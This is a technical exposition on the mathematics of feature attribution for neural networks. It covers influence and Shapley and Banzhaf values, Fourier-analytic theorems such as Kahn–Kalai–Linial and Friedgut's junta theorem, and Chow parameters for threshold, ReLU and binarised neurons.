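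The most direct continuation is *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026). The paper defines an explanation as informative if, on a finite random sample, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the prediction itself does not. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if the functions' steepness is capped, because a tiny change to the function near x can set the gradient there to anything. They become informative if the rate at which the gradient changes is also limited. SHAP is informative for decision trees only if their depth is bounded.

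Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on the cells of a fixed grid, if the data can fall in every cell. Masks form a grid of this kind with two cells per feature, so the proof also applies to functions of masks. A large enough sample includes every mask and determines the function, so any score that excludes at least one candidate function is informative about behaviour on masks. When the data are confined to the grid's diagonal, however, they show that SHAP also depends on cells in which no data ever fall. Changing the function in those cells can produce any SHAP values without altering any prediction on real data. Influence over masks has the same problem if the goal is to understand the model's behaviour on unmasked inputs.

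*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that one nearly duplicates another. In its simulations with two features of equal effect, the ranking flipped close to half the time at every level of correlation. When the effects are equal, the theorem also applies to conditional SHAP, which fills in missing features in line with those present. It applies to rankings by influence too, which can describe one trained network exactly and still change when someone retrains the network.

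### Noise in the outputs

The outputs themselves can also be noisy. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) studies this problem for training data, where the "features" are training examples and the value of a set is the accuracy of a network trained on it. Training is partly random, so the same set can give different accuracies on different runs.

Wang and Jia define the safety margin as the smallest change to the table of set values that can reverse the order of a pair of examples when the true values separate them by at least τ on average at every set size. They measure the change by its Euclidean length over all 2ⁿ entries. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any semivalue, τ · 2^(n/2 − 1). Leave-one-out has a margin of τ, and the Shapley value falls in between. With n = 20, the margins are τ for leave-one-out, about 13τ for Shapley and 512τ for Banzhaf. An adversary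 does the most damage by disturbing the sets with the largest weights, but the Banzhaf value weights all sets equally. Its margin amounts to a typical error of τ/2 per set, however many features there are.

In an experiment that ranked 20 images from the CIFAR-10 dataset in five runs with different random seeds, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out. A more stable ranking isn't necessarily a better one, though. When Wang and Jia used the scores to find mislabelled examples, Banzhaf did best overall, but Shapley was clearly ahead on several of the thirteen datasets, including a fraud dataset (0.65 against 0.47 on the F1 measure of accuracy).

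The theorem covers only semivalues, and influence is not one. The Fourier formula gives a comparable bound for influence. The square root of a feature's influence can change by no more than the root-mean-square error in the outputs. Random noise still biases influence, because the differences in output are squared. Independent noise of variance σ² at each mask raises every influence by σ²/2 on average, so an irrelevant feature no longer scores zero. The same noise averages out in a Banzhaf value. The bias arises when the output is a randomly sampled answer, but not when a fixed network always returns the same score for the same mask.

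### Properties side by side

| Property | Influence | Banzhaf value | Shapley value | Gradient at the input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier formula (sets S containing i) | Σ f̂(S)² | 2f̂({i}) | 2 Σ f̂(S)/\|S\|, odd sizes only | None | None, unless the network's surface is F |
| Same for any two networks that agree on all masks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shows direction | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
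| Additive across functions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sum over features | Total influence | No fixed total | Output with all present minus output with all removed | No fixed total | Output at the input minus output at the baseline |
| Zero if the feature changes nothing on any mask | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| Zero only if the feature changes nothing on any mask | Yes | No | No | No | No |
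| Selector's control input | ½ | 0 | 0 | Depends on the network | Depends on the network |
| Within the terms of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem | No, but the same construction defeats it | No, but the same construction defeats it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wang and Jia's safety margin | Not defined | Largest of all semivalues | Smaller | Not defined | Not defined |

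## What do the theorems guarantee about which inputs matter?

A feature with zero influence never changes the output, so it can be safely ignored. Measured influences are rarely exactly zero, but a short theorem shows what we lose by ignoring the features with the least influence, such as the bottom nine hundred of a thousand attention heads. Several deeper theorems describe what a function must look like when its total influence is small, but some of them guarantee almost nothing for realistic values.

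### The cost of ignoring features

Choose a set J of features to keep. For each setting of the kept switches, average the output over all settings of the others, and call the result f_J. Averaging turns a product x^S into zero if S contains a dropped feature and leaves it alone otherwise. So f_J consists of the Fourier terms whose sets lie inside J, and Parseval's identity gives the mean squared error:

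E[(f − f_J)²] = Σ f̂(S)², over the sets S that contain at least one dropped feature.

Infᵢ[f] adds up f̂(S)² over the sets that contain i, so summing the influences of all dropped features counts every set in this formula at least once, and

E[(f − f_J)²] ≤ Σ Infᵢ[f], over the dropped features i.

Suppose the output has variance 1 and each of the 900 dropped heads has influence at most 0.0001. By the removal bound, the error is at most 900 × 0.0001 = 0.09, so some function of the other 100 heads explains at least 91 per cent of the variance, though it may need interactions among them. No function of the kept features has a smaller error than f_J, whose error is at least the largest influence among the dropped features.

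Signed scores have no such guarantee. The selector's control x₁ has Shapley and Banzhaf values of zero, so a reader might drop it. Averaging over x₁ leaves ½x₂ + ½x₃ and discards ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃. The resulting error is ¼ + ¼ = ½, which is exactly the influence of x₁ and half the function's variance of 1.

For a ±1 output, the bound also limits how often predictions are wrong. If we give the dropped switches fresh random values one at a time, each replacement flips its switch half the time, so it changes the output with probability Infᵢ/2. All the replacements together change the output with probability at most half the summed influence. Predicting the sign of f_J is wrong no more often than this random completion. For the selector without x₁, the sign prediction is wrong on a quarter of the masks.

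The bound can far exceed the true error, because it counts a set once for every dropped feature in it. For the parity of 100 features, dropping 99 of them gives a bound of 99, while the true error is 1. If f has degree at most d, the bound is at most d times the true error.

A more serious limitation is that f_J averages over the dropped features, whereas pruning a network switches them off permanently. Take a function that outputs x₁ unless 30 backup features are all absent, in which case it outputs −1. The backups' influences add up to about three in a hundred million, so ignoring them causes almost no error on random masks. Deleting all 30, however, leaves a function that outputs −1 whatever the value of x₁.

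### How much weight large interactions can carry

Total influence is the sum of k · Wᵏ over all degrees k. The part of that sum from degree k upwards is at least k times the weight there, so

weight at degree k or more ≤ I[f]/k.

For a Boolean function with total influence 2, at most 10 per cent of the weight lies at degree 20 or more. Subtracting the variance gives a tighter bound. Total influence counts the weight on each set once per member, while the variance counts the weight on each non-empty set once. The difference I[f] − Var[f] therefore counts the weight on each set of size k or more at least k − 1 times, so the total weight on those sets is at most (I[f] − Var[f])/(k − 1). With variance 1, this lowers the bound from 10 per cent to about 5.

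The case k = 2 is the useful one for attribution, because it covers all interactions at once. Their combined weight is at most I[f] − Var[f], so the best additive explanation has

R² ≥ 2 − I[f]/Var[f].

If total influence is 1.2 times the variance, additive scores, one per feature, can explain at least 80 per cent of the output's variation. The selector's ratio is 1.5, so at least 50 per cent is guaranteed, and additive scores explain no more than that. The majority of three has the same ratio, but additive scores explain 75 per cent of its variation. When the ratio is above 2, the formula gives no guarantee.

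A large total influence does not imply large interactions. O'Donnell's example is the majority function on n inputs, whose total influence grows like 0.8√n even though most of its weight stays at low degree. With 10,000 inputs, the total influence is about 80, so the bound allows up to 80 per cent of the weight to be at degree 100 or more.

Noise sensitivity gives a better answer here. In Fourier terms,

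NS_δ[f] = ½ Σ (1 − (1 − 2δ)ᵏ) · Wᵏ.

The factor in brackets grows with k and is at least 1 − e⁻² (about 0.86) once k reaches 1/δ, so the weight at degree 1/δ or more is at most 2.32 · NS_δ[f]. For a large majority vote, flipping 1 per cent of the inputs changes the result about 6.4 per cent of the time, so at most 15 per cent of the weight lies at degree 100 or more, however many inputs there are. If a classifier changes its output on 1 per cent of masks when each switch flips with probability 0.05, at most 2.3 per cent of its weight lies at degree 20 or more.

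### Noise-stable influence and short lists

At most I[f]/ε features can have influence ε or more, since the influences sum to the total influence I[f]. This guarantees a short list only if total influence is small, and for parity the list contains every feature.

Adding noise guarantees a short list of influential features in every case. The ρ-stable influence introduced earlier, Infᵢ^(ρ)[f], also called noise-stable influence, multiplies each f̂(S)² by ρ^(|S|−1), so a feature gets less credit for taking part in large interactions. If ρ = 1 − δ, where δ is now the probability of re-randomising a switch, and f has variance at most 1, then at most 1/(δε) features can have a ρ-stable influence of ε or more.

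The proof sums the noise-stable influences of all features. In this sum, each set of size k contributes its squared Fourier coefficient times k(1 − δ)^(k−1). That factor is k times the smallest of the k numbers 1, (1 − δ), …, (1 − δ)^(k−1), so it is at most their sum, which is less than 1/δ for any δ below 1. The total influence is therefore at most Var[f]/δ. Since Var[f] is at most 1, at most 1/(δε) features can have a noise-stable influence of ε or more.

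With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 200 features, regardless of how many the model has. The true limit is at most 77, because the factor k · 0.9^(k−1) never exceeds 3.88.

A short list may leave out features that matter. In the parity of 100 features, each feature has a noise-stable influence of 0.9⁹⁹, about 0.00003, so none is listed, although flipping any one feature changes the output at every mask. Noise-stable influence alone therefore doesn't bound the error from removing features, but it does give a useful bound if large interactions are weak. The discount factor for a set of at most k features is at least ρ^(k−1), so the error from dropping features is at most the sum of their noise-stable influences divided by ρ^(k−1), plus the weight above degree k. For ρ = 0.9 and k = 5, the division multiplies the sum by only 1.52.

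### Must some feature stand out?

Total influence is at least the variance, a fact known as the Poincaré inequality. Some feature must therefore have influence at least Var[f]/n, which for a balanced function of 1,000 features is 0.001. (A balanced function outputs +1 and −1 equally often, so its variance is 1.) The Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem improves on this by a logarithm. Every Boolean function has a feature with influence at least

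c · Var[f] · (log n)/n,

where c is a fixed constant.

The proof rests on a consequence of hypercontractivity, a general result on how strongly noise smooths a function. If a set contains a share α of all masks, a random mask and its noisy copy at ρ = 1/3 both land in it with probability at most α^(3/2). For a set holding 1 per cent of masks, that bound is one in a thousand. O'Donnell applies the bound to the set of masks at which feature i is pivotal, whose share is Infᵢ, and concludes that Infᵢ^(1/3) ≤ (Infᵢ)^(3/2).

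Now sum this over all features of a balanced function. Let M be the largest influence and I the total.

- The left side is Σ |S| · 3^(1−|S|) · f̂(S)², which is at least 3 · Σ 3^(−|S|) · f̂(S)². The squared coefficients add up to 1 and their average degree is I, so by convexity this is at least 3^(1−I).
- The right side is at most √M · I, because each Infᵢ^(3/2) is at most √M · Infᵢ.

Rearranging gives M ≥ 9^(1−I)/I². The logarithm comes from comparing this bound with the average influence, I/n. If I is of order log n or more, the average is already at least of order (log n)/n. If I is smaller, the bound implies that at least one feature has influence well above the average.

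Ben-Or and Linial had already found a function showing that the logarithm can't be improved. In this function, which they called "tribes", the features form equal groups, and the output is +1 if at least one group is complete. With 1,024 groups of ten, the output is +1 on 63 per cent of masks. A feature matters only if the other nine in its group are present and no other group is complete, so its influence is 0.0007. A network that detected any of a thousand ten-part patterns would behave like this, and no single part would look important.

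A group of features can still have a lot of control over the output. O'Donnell uses the theorem to show that, for any monotone function whose average output is at least −0.99, holding some set of order n/log n features on raises the average to at least 0.99. In the tribes function, holding ten features on is enough to fix the output at +1.

### Friedgut's junta theorem

A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its variables. By Friedgut's theorem, a Boolean function with total influence I agrees with some junta on all but a share ε of masks. This junta depends on at most 2^(O(I/ε)) features, where O hides a constant factor. These are the features with influence above a threshold, so the top features in an influence ranking are enough to reproduce the function's output on all but a share ε of masks.

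The argument combines the earlier bounds. Let k = I/ε, so that the weight above degree k is at most ε. Drop every feature with influence below a threshold τ. Their noise-stable influences at ρ = 1/3 sum to at most √τ · I, and undoing the discount for sets of size up to k multiplies this by at most 3ᵏ. Setting τ = ε²/(I² · 9ᵏ) brings this part of the error down to ε as well. The mean squared error is then at most 2ε, and the sign of f_J is wrong on at most a share ε of masks. Since influences sum to I, at most I/τ features can reach the threshold, which is

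I³ · 9ᵏ/ε².

For I = 2 and ε = 0.1, the junta size is about 10²² features. The table gives the Kahn–Kalai–Linial formula and this junta size for balanced functions.

| Total influence | Largest influence, guaranteed by the formula | Average influence with 1,000 features | Junta size allowed at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 10²² |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.003 | 10³² |
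| 5 | 0.000006 | 0.005 | 6 × 10⁵¹ |

With 1,000 features, the formula gives a stronger bound than the plain average only if total influence is below about 2.8. So whatever the total, some feature must have influence of at least 0.0028, compared with 0.001 from the Poincaré inequality. With a million features, the improvement is a factor of five, which would still hardly change how anyone reads a ranking.

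The junta sizes exceed the number of features in any model. For I = 2, the sharper bound on high-degree weight given above halves k, but the junta size is still about three trillion. No proof could remove the exponential, because approximating the tribes function requires it. Tribes has a total influence of only 7.4 on 10,240 features, yet a rule that uses only half of the groups is wrong on about 24 per cent of masks. Rothvoss (2025), in the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, remarks that the theorem is informative only if I is at most ε · log n. For a million features and ε = 0.1, this limit is about 1.4 before any constants, and a balanced function has a total influence of at least 1. Kelman, Kindler and colleagues, in *Towards a Proof of the Fourier-Entropy Conjecture?*, describe a logarithmic barrier for both theorems, which characterise functions well when total influence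 is far below log n but become useless when it is far above.

The bounds have much better constants for functions of exactly low degree. O'Donnell proves that if a Boolean function has degree at most d, each influence is either zero or at least 2^(1−d). The influences sum to at most d, so at most d · 2^(d−1) features matter. For degree 3, that is at most 12 features, each with influence of at least ¼. Kindler and Safra (2004) extended this to functions with only a small weight above degree k, and showed that these are close to juntas whose size does not depend on n. That weight has to be very small, since a majority vote has most of its weight at low degree but is not close to any junta on a small share of its inputs.

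Friedgut's theorem also implies that most of the Fourier weight lies on at most 2^O((I/ε)²) coefficients. Methods such as *SPEX* rely on that number being small. In 1996 Friedgut and Kalai conjectured that the entropy of the squared coefficients, a measure of how widely they are spread, is at most a constant times total influence. If true, this would reduce the exponent to O(I/ε). The conjecture was still open in November 2026, when *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* described attempts to bound the entropy by other measures of complexity.

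### Class labels, logits and probabilities

The removal bound, the two bounds on high-degree weight and the limit on noise-stable influences use only the Fourier formulas, so they hold for any real-valued output. One such output is a logit, the raw score a model gives to an answer before converting scores into probabilities. Influence on a logit is measured in squared logits, and dividing it by the logit's variance turns it back into a share of the variance. For real-valued outputs, the bound from noise sensitivity uses a quarter of the mean squared change in output instead of the probability that the label changes.

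The theorems of Kahn, Kalai and Linial and of Friedgut need ±1 outputs. A logit to which n words contribute equally shows why:

f(x) = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n.

The function's variance and total influence are both 1. A balanced Boolean function with total influence 1 must equal a single input or its negation, but here each of the n words has influence 1/n. Keeping m of the words leaves an error of 1 − m/n, so no small set of words approximates the function well.

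A high R² also means something different for a class label than for a logit. The Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem states that if a balanced ±1 output has weight 1 − δ at degree 1, the output equals one switch, or its negation, on all but a share of order δ of the masks. O'Donnell gives the share as roughly δ/4 for small δ. So if an additive explanation reaches an R² of 0.96 on a balanced class label, a single feature or its negation matches the label on about 99 per cent of masks. If the label instead depends on many features, all with equal Chow parameters, R² cannot go much above 2/π, or about 0.64. For a logit, an R² of 0.96 is compatible with a thousand features contributing equally.

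Probabilities are an intermediate case, because they are real-valued but bounded. According to *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), Irit Dinur, Friedgut, Kindler and O'Donnell proved a junta theorem for bounded functions of degree d, with a junta of 2^(O(d))/ε² variables. The theorem implies that some variable is influential, but the influence it guarantees shrinks exponentially as the degree grows. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that the guaranteed influence shrinks only polynomially, which they needed for a result on the limits of quantum computers.

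Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proved in November 2026 that every function with values between −1 and 1 and degree at most d has a variable with influence at least c · Var[f]^(5/2)/d⁶, for an absolute constant c. A research system running a non-public Anthropic model found the proof, and PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) includes a complete formalisation that a computer can check. The bound does not depend on the number of features, so a low-degree class probability that varies noticeably cannot spread its dependence evenly over arbitrarily many words. The guaranteed influence is again tiny. In the version for outputs between 0 and 1, it is (ε/d)⁷ for variance ε, or about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ with variance 0.1 and degree 3. The Poincaré inequality already guarantees more than this for any model with under a billion features.

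These theorems average over uniformly random masks, so their guarantees apply to that distribution. For the AND of 30 features, the removal bound allows dropping all 30, because the constant −1 is correct on every mask except the complete input. Analogous theorems exist for other ways of drawing masks. For example, *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) shows that versions of the conjecture for several natural distributions are equivalent, with losses that grow as the probability of keeping a feature approaches 0 or 1.

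## What do Chow parameters reveal about a single neuron?

Guarantees that hold for every Boolean function are weak because such a function can be almost anything. An idealised neuron, the kind of threshold device that Chow studied, is far more restricted. It always has the form

f(x) = sign(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ).

The xᵢ may be the on/off states of neurons in the layer below or the entries of a mask, and w₀ sets the threshold. A function of this form is a linear threshold function. The n + 1 Chow parameters of such a neuron (its average output and its correlation with each input) are enough to identify it.

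### Chow's theorem

Chow proved in 1961 that if f is a linear threshold function and g is any Boolean function with the same Chow parameters, then g equals f at every mask. The proof takes a few lines. Write ℓ(x) for the weighted sum w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and nudge w₀ if necessary so that ℓ is never exactly zero. Multiply the difference f − g by ℓ and average over all masks:

E[(f − g) · ℓ] = w₀ · (f̂(∅) − ĝ(∅)) + Σ wᵢ · (f̂({i}) − ĝ({i})) = 0,

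because every bracket on the right is zero. Where f and g differ, f − g has the same sign as f, which is the sign of ℓ, so the product is positive. Everywhere else the product is zero. An average of non-negative numbers can be zero only if all of them are, so f and g never differ.

The same steps work if g takes any values between −1 and 1, and the inputs don't have to be fair coin flips. If E is the average over a dataset of recorded activity patterns, the average output and the averages of the output times each input determine the neuron's output on every pattern in the dataset. But those averages also reflect correlations among the inputs, so they are not clean scores for single inputs.

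A function that is not a threshold function can share all its Chow parameters with another function. If we reverse the selector's control, so that x₁ = +1 selects x₃ instead of x₂, all four Chow parameters stay the same. Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden (2018), in *Public Projects, Boolean Functions, and the Borders of Border's Theorem*, explain the difference geometrically. The Chow parameters of all bounded functions, plotted as points in n + 1 dimensions, fill a solid with flat faces whose corners are exactly the threshold functions. The selector lies halfway between two corners, the functions x₂ and x₃.

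The theorem also limits the number of threshold functions. Each Chow parameter takes one of 2ⁿ + 1 values, so ten inputs allow at most about 2¹¹⁰ threshold functions, out of 2¹⁰²⁴ Boolean functions.

### Weights and Chow parameters

The obvious way to describe a neuron is to list its weights, but the weights can mislead. Consider

sign(3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃).

Any two of these inputs outweigh the third, so the neuron computes the majority of three. All three Chow parameters are ½, although x₁ has a weight 50 per cent larger than the others. In sign(10x₁ + x₂ + … + x₉), the last eight inputs have non-zero weights but no effect on the output.

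Voting systems have had the same problem. *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (Bennett, De and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the European Economic Community of 1957, where a decision needed 12 of 17 votes. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium two each, and Luxembourg one. Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome, because the other five members' votes always added up to an even number and so could never total exactly 11.

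A neuron has only one set of Chow parameters, even though many sets of weights give the same neuron. Since each input of a threshold neuron pushes the output in only one direction, the size of an input's Chow parameter (half the size of its Banzhaf value) equals its influence. O'Donnell notes that an input with a larger weight never has a smaller influence, though inputs with different weights can have equal influence.

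Chow parameters are also nearly proportional to the weights when no weight dominates. Suppose the weights are scaled so their squares sum to 1, and let τ be the largest. Bennett and colleagues use an earlier result that the Chow parameters then equal the weights times a constant, with a total squared error of order √τ. The constant is about 0.8 when w₀ = 0. For a majority of 101 inputs, each scaled weight is 0.0995, so the predicted Chow parameter is 0.0794, and the true value is 0.0796. So for a neuron with a thousand weights of similar size, Chow parameters add little to the weights themselves. They are most useful when there are few inputs or when a few weights are much larger than the rest.

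### Recovering a neuron from its Chow parameters

Chow's proof gives no method for finding the neuron. Engineers in the 1960s wanted one because Chow parameters are easy to compute from a table of outputs, and they compiled lookup tables for threshold functions of up to eight inputs. *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* (De, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2012) describes an exact method that solves a linear program with one variable per mask. Its running time is exponential in n, and a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. Gopalan and colleagues prove that even deciding whether some bounded function has a given list of Chow parameters is as hard as counting the solutions of difficult combinatorial problems.

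Approximate recovery is feasible in principle, but it needs a version of Chow's theorem that tolerates small errors. Let d be the Euclidean distance between the Chow parameters of f and g. The simple direction is that f and g must disagree on at least d²/4 of the masks, so two neurons whose Chow parameters are 0.2 apart disagree on at least 1 per cent of masks.

The converse is harder. With the weights, including w₀, scaled so that their squares sum to 1, the identity in Chow's proof gives E[|f − g| · |ℓ|] ≤ d. When d is small, this forces f and g to agree on most masks where ℓ is far from zero, but the bound is weak on masks where the neuron is close to its threshold. *Degree-d Chow Parameters Robustly Determine Degree-d PTFs (and Algorithmic Applications)* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2018) identifies this as the main obstacle, because some neurons are very close to their threshold on a large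 share of masks.

For a neuron with very many weights of similar size and w₀ = 0, the obstacle is mild. The sum ℓ follows a bell curve, so it lies within m of zero on a fraction of about 0.8m of the masks. Disagreements outside that range cover at most a fraction d/(2m) of the masks. Choosing m to minimize the sum of these two fractions gives a total of about 1.26√d, so a Chow distance of 0.0001 limits disagreement to about 1.3 per cent of the masks.

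In *The Chow Parameters Problem*, O'Donnell and Servedio proved the first bound that holds for every threshold neuron and does not depend on n. They used it in the first efficient recovery algorithm, which tries many weight settings for the few most influential inputs and uses the Chow parameters as the weights of the others. The algorithm then keeps a candidate whose Chow parameters match the target. De and colleagues avoid this search by building a weighted sum, clipped between −1 and 1, whose Chow parameters match the target, and then taking its sign.

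| Work | Given | Recovered | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues, exact method | All Chow parameters, exactly | The neuron | 2^O(n) |
| O'Donnell and Servedio | All, approximately | A neuron that disagrees on at most ε of masks | About n², times 2^(2^Õ(1/ε²)) |
| De and colleagues, main method | All, approximately | The same | About n², times (1/ε)^O(log²(1/ε)) |
| Bennett and colleagues | Some of them | A neuron that matches those to within ε | Polynomial in n and 2^poly(1/ε) |
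| Diakonikolas and Kane | All coefficients up to degree d, approximately | A degree-d threshold function that disagrees on at most ε of masks | About n^(2d), times a very large function of 1/ε |

The two approximate methods differ in their dependence on ε. With every hidden constant set to 1 and ε = 0.1, the factor is 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ for O'Donnell and Servedio and about 10¹¹ for De and colleagues. De and colleagues' method would also need Chow parameters accurate to about 10⁻¹¹, far more precise than random masks can provide. These are worst-case figures, and the bell-curve calculation above suggests that neurons with evenly spread weights are much easier.

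Bennett and colleagues' result applies when a user has scores for only some inputs. It gives a neuron consistent with those scores, but that neuron may not resemble the original because the missing inputs could have had any weights.

Diakonikolas and Kane go beyond single neurons to functions that output the sign of a degree-d polynomial. Chow's proof still shows that g equals f if the two match on every Fourier coefficient of degree up to d. The selector is the sign of its own degree-2 expansion, so its seven coefficients of degree up to 2 identify it, although its four Chow parameters do not. With 1,000 inputs, there are 500,501 such coefficients. Diakonikolas and Kane also prove that approximate coefficients are enough. The accuracy their proof requires does not depend on n, but it tightens as ε shrinks at the rate of the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials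 of fixed height. They believe the true requirement is much milder.

### Fourier weight, influence and noise

At least half of a threshold neuron's Fourier weight lies at degrees 0 and 1. O'Donnell's proof starts from f · ℓ = |ℓ|. The average of |ℓ| is therefore the dot product of the weight vector and the vector of Chow parameters, so it is at most the product of their lengths. By Khintchine's inequality, the average is also at least 1/√2 times the length of the weight vector. The vector of Chow parameters therefore has length at least 1/√2, and its squared entries sum to at least ½.

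*A robust Khintchine inequality, and algorithms for computing optimal constants* (De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2012) traces this bound to 1994 and works towards the exact minimum. O'Donnell conjectures that this minimum is 2/π (about 0.64), which the majority function approaches as n grows.

For a balanced neuron, the bound means that additive scores explain at least 50 per cent of the output's variation. For a neuron that rarely fires, it guarantees much less, because nearly all the weight may lie at degree 0, which reflects only the average output. For example, the AND of seven inputs is a threshold function that fires on one mask in 128. Degrees 0 and 1 hold over 97 per cent of its weight, yet additive scores explain only 5.5 per cent of its variation. An inequality in O'Donnell's textbook implies that for any Boolean function that is +1 on 1 per cent of masks, additive scores can explain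 at most about 9 per cent of the variation. The Chow parameters still identify such a neuron among all Boolean functions, but adding them up does not predict its output well.

The total influence of a threshold neuron with n inputs is at most √n, because it is the sum of the absolute values of n Chow parameters whose squares sum to at most 1. Majority has the largest total influence of any monotone function on an odd number of inputs. With 101 inputs, its total influence is about 8, compared with 101 for parity.

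The lower bound on Fourier weight also sets a minimum for the largest influence. In a balanced threshold neuron with n inputs, the squares of the Chow parameters sum to at least ½, so the largest influence is at least 1/√(2n). With 1,000 inputs, this minimum is 0.022, about eight times the 0.0028 that the Kahn–Kalai–Linial formula guarantees for balanced functions in general.

The bound on a threshold neuron's noise sensitivity does not depend on the number of inputs, n. Peres proved in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority* that if each input flips with probability δ, the neuron's output changes with probability at most 2√δ, and at most about 0.8√δ when δ is small. For a majority vote over many inputs, the probability is about 0.64√δ.

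O'Donnell's version of the argument takes δ = 1/m, sorts the inputs at random into m blocks, and flips one block chosen at random. Each input then flips with probability 1/m, independently of the others, as the noise requires. If each block is treated as a single switch that flips all its members, the output is a threshold function of the m switches. Its total influence is therefore at most √m, so a randomly chosen block changes the output with probability at most √m/m = √δ.

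With δ = 0.01, any threshold neuron changes its output at most 10 per cent of the time, however many inputs it has, while the parity of 101 inputs changes 43 per cent of the time. Peres asked whether simple majority is the most noise-sensitive threshold function when n is large and δ is small. Sivakanth Gopi and others disproved the stronger conjecture that this holds for every odd n and every noise level by finding a counterexample with five inputs.

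### Stacked neurons

None of these results carries over unchanged to networks in which one neuron feeds another. For example, two hidden neurons can compute the OR and the AND of x₁ and x₂, and an output neuron can compute XOR by firing when the OR is on and the AND is off. Each of the three neurons has Chow parameters of size ½ on its own inputs, and these determine its function by Chow's theorem, but the network's Chow parameters are all zero. The same construction computes the parity of n inputs with n hidden neurons. The k-th hidden neuron fires if at least k inputs are on, and the output neuron adds the hidden neurons' outputs with alternating signs.

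Chow parameters therefore determine a single neuron but not always a multilayer network. The Chow parameters of all its neurons would together determine the network, because they determine each neuron, but the Chow parameters of the network as a whole may be useless.

Peres's bound weakens more gradually as neurons are added. If a function depends on its inputs only through s threshold neurons, its output can change only if one of those neurons changes, so its noise sensitivity is at most s√δ when 1/δ is a whole number. With 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.0001, parity changes its output 43 per cent of the time, while each threshold neuron changes its output at most 1 per cent of the time. A network with one hidden layer therefore needs at least 44 threshold neurons in that layer to compute parity.

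### ReLU and GELU neurons

Neurons in current networks output real numbers. A ReLU neuron outputs its summed input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU. Neither is a threshold function, and their inputs are not restricted to ±1.

Masking the neuron's direct inputs solves part of the problem. Suppose input i has the value aᵢ on some example, and removing it means replacing it with rᵢ. Then the summed input is a linear function of the mask, in which switch i has weight wᵢ(aᵢ − rᵢ)/2. For both ReLU and GELU neurons, the mask therefore determines whether the sum is positive through a linear threshold function, so Chow's theorem applies. The weights depend on the example, so the Chow parameters do too. If the switches mask tokens several layers below, the sum is no longer linear in the mask and the theorem no longer applies.

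The size of the output is a different matter. On two ±1 inputs,

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂,

and the linear function ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ has the same Chow parameters. So they no longer distinguish the neuron from every other function. A small change to Chow's proof does show that they distinguish it from every other ReLU neuron. Let f and g be the outputs of two ReLU neurons with summed inputs ℓ and k. If their Chow parameters agree, then E[(f − g) · (ℓ − k)] = 0 by the same calculation as before. A larger sum never gives a smaller ReLU output, so the product is never negative, and it must be zero at every mask, which requires f = g. The argument fails for GELU, whose output dips slightly below zero for moderately negative sums before it rises.

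Chow parameters can also be defined for normally distributed inputs. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2020) calculates them for a network with one hidden layer and no thresholds. The vector of degree-1 parameters is a constant times the sum of the hidden neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight. For one neuron, this gives the direction of its weights. If two neurons have opposite weight vectors and equal output weights, their degree-1 parameters cancel, even though together the neurons compute the absolute value of a weighted sum, which depends on the inputs.

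No published study appears to have used Chow parameters to explain individual neurons in a large model. The theorems above make this plausible for a neuron's on/off state when its direct inputs are masked, but nobody seems to have tested whether the resulting scores are more informative than the effective weights.

### Binarised neurons

Some networks do consist of threshold neurons. In a binarised network, inputs and activations take only two values, and researchers have computed the exact function of such neurons. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, turn each neuron into a decision diagram, a flow chart that checks one input at a time and ends in "fires" or "does not fire". One of their examples has inputs A, B and C that are 0 or 1, and it fires if

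1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

The neuron fires when at least one of A and B is 1 if C is 0, but only when both are 1 if C is 1. This is the majority of A, B and not-C, so the Chow parameters are ½, ½ and −½ even though the three weights have different sizes.

In the worst case, the diagram for n inputs has on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes, and compiling a neuron is NP-hard in general. Compiling is much easier when the weights are whole numbers, because the diagram then needs only on the order of n · W nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. For 200 inputs with weights of ±1 and a threshold of zero, that is about 40,000 nodes instead of 10³⁰. Shi and colleagues scale up real-valued weights and truncate them to whole numbers, which lets them handle neurons and networks with hundreds of features, where earlier work managed dozens.

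A diagram of this kind makes exact Chow parameters easy to compute. Counting the inputs on which the neuron fires takes time proportional to the diagram's size. The Chow parameter of switch i is the count with i on minus the count with i off, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. This requires no sampling, so it measures very small influences as accurately as large ones.

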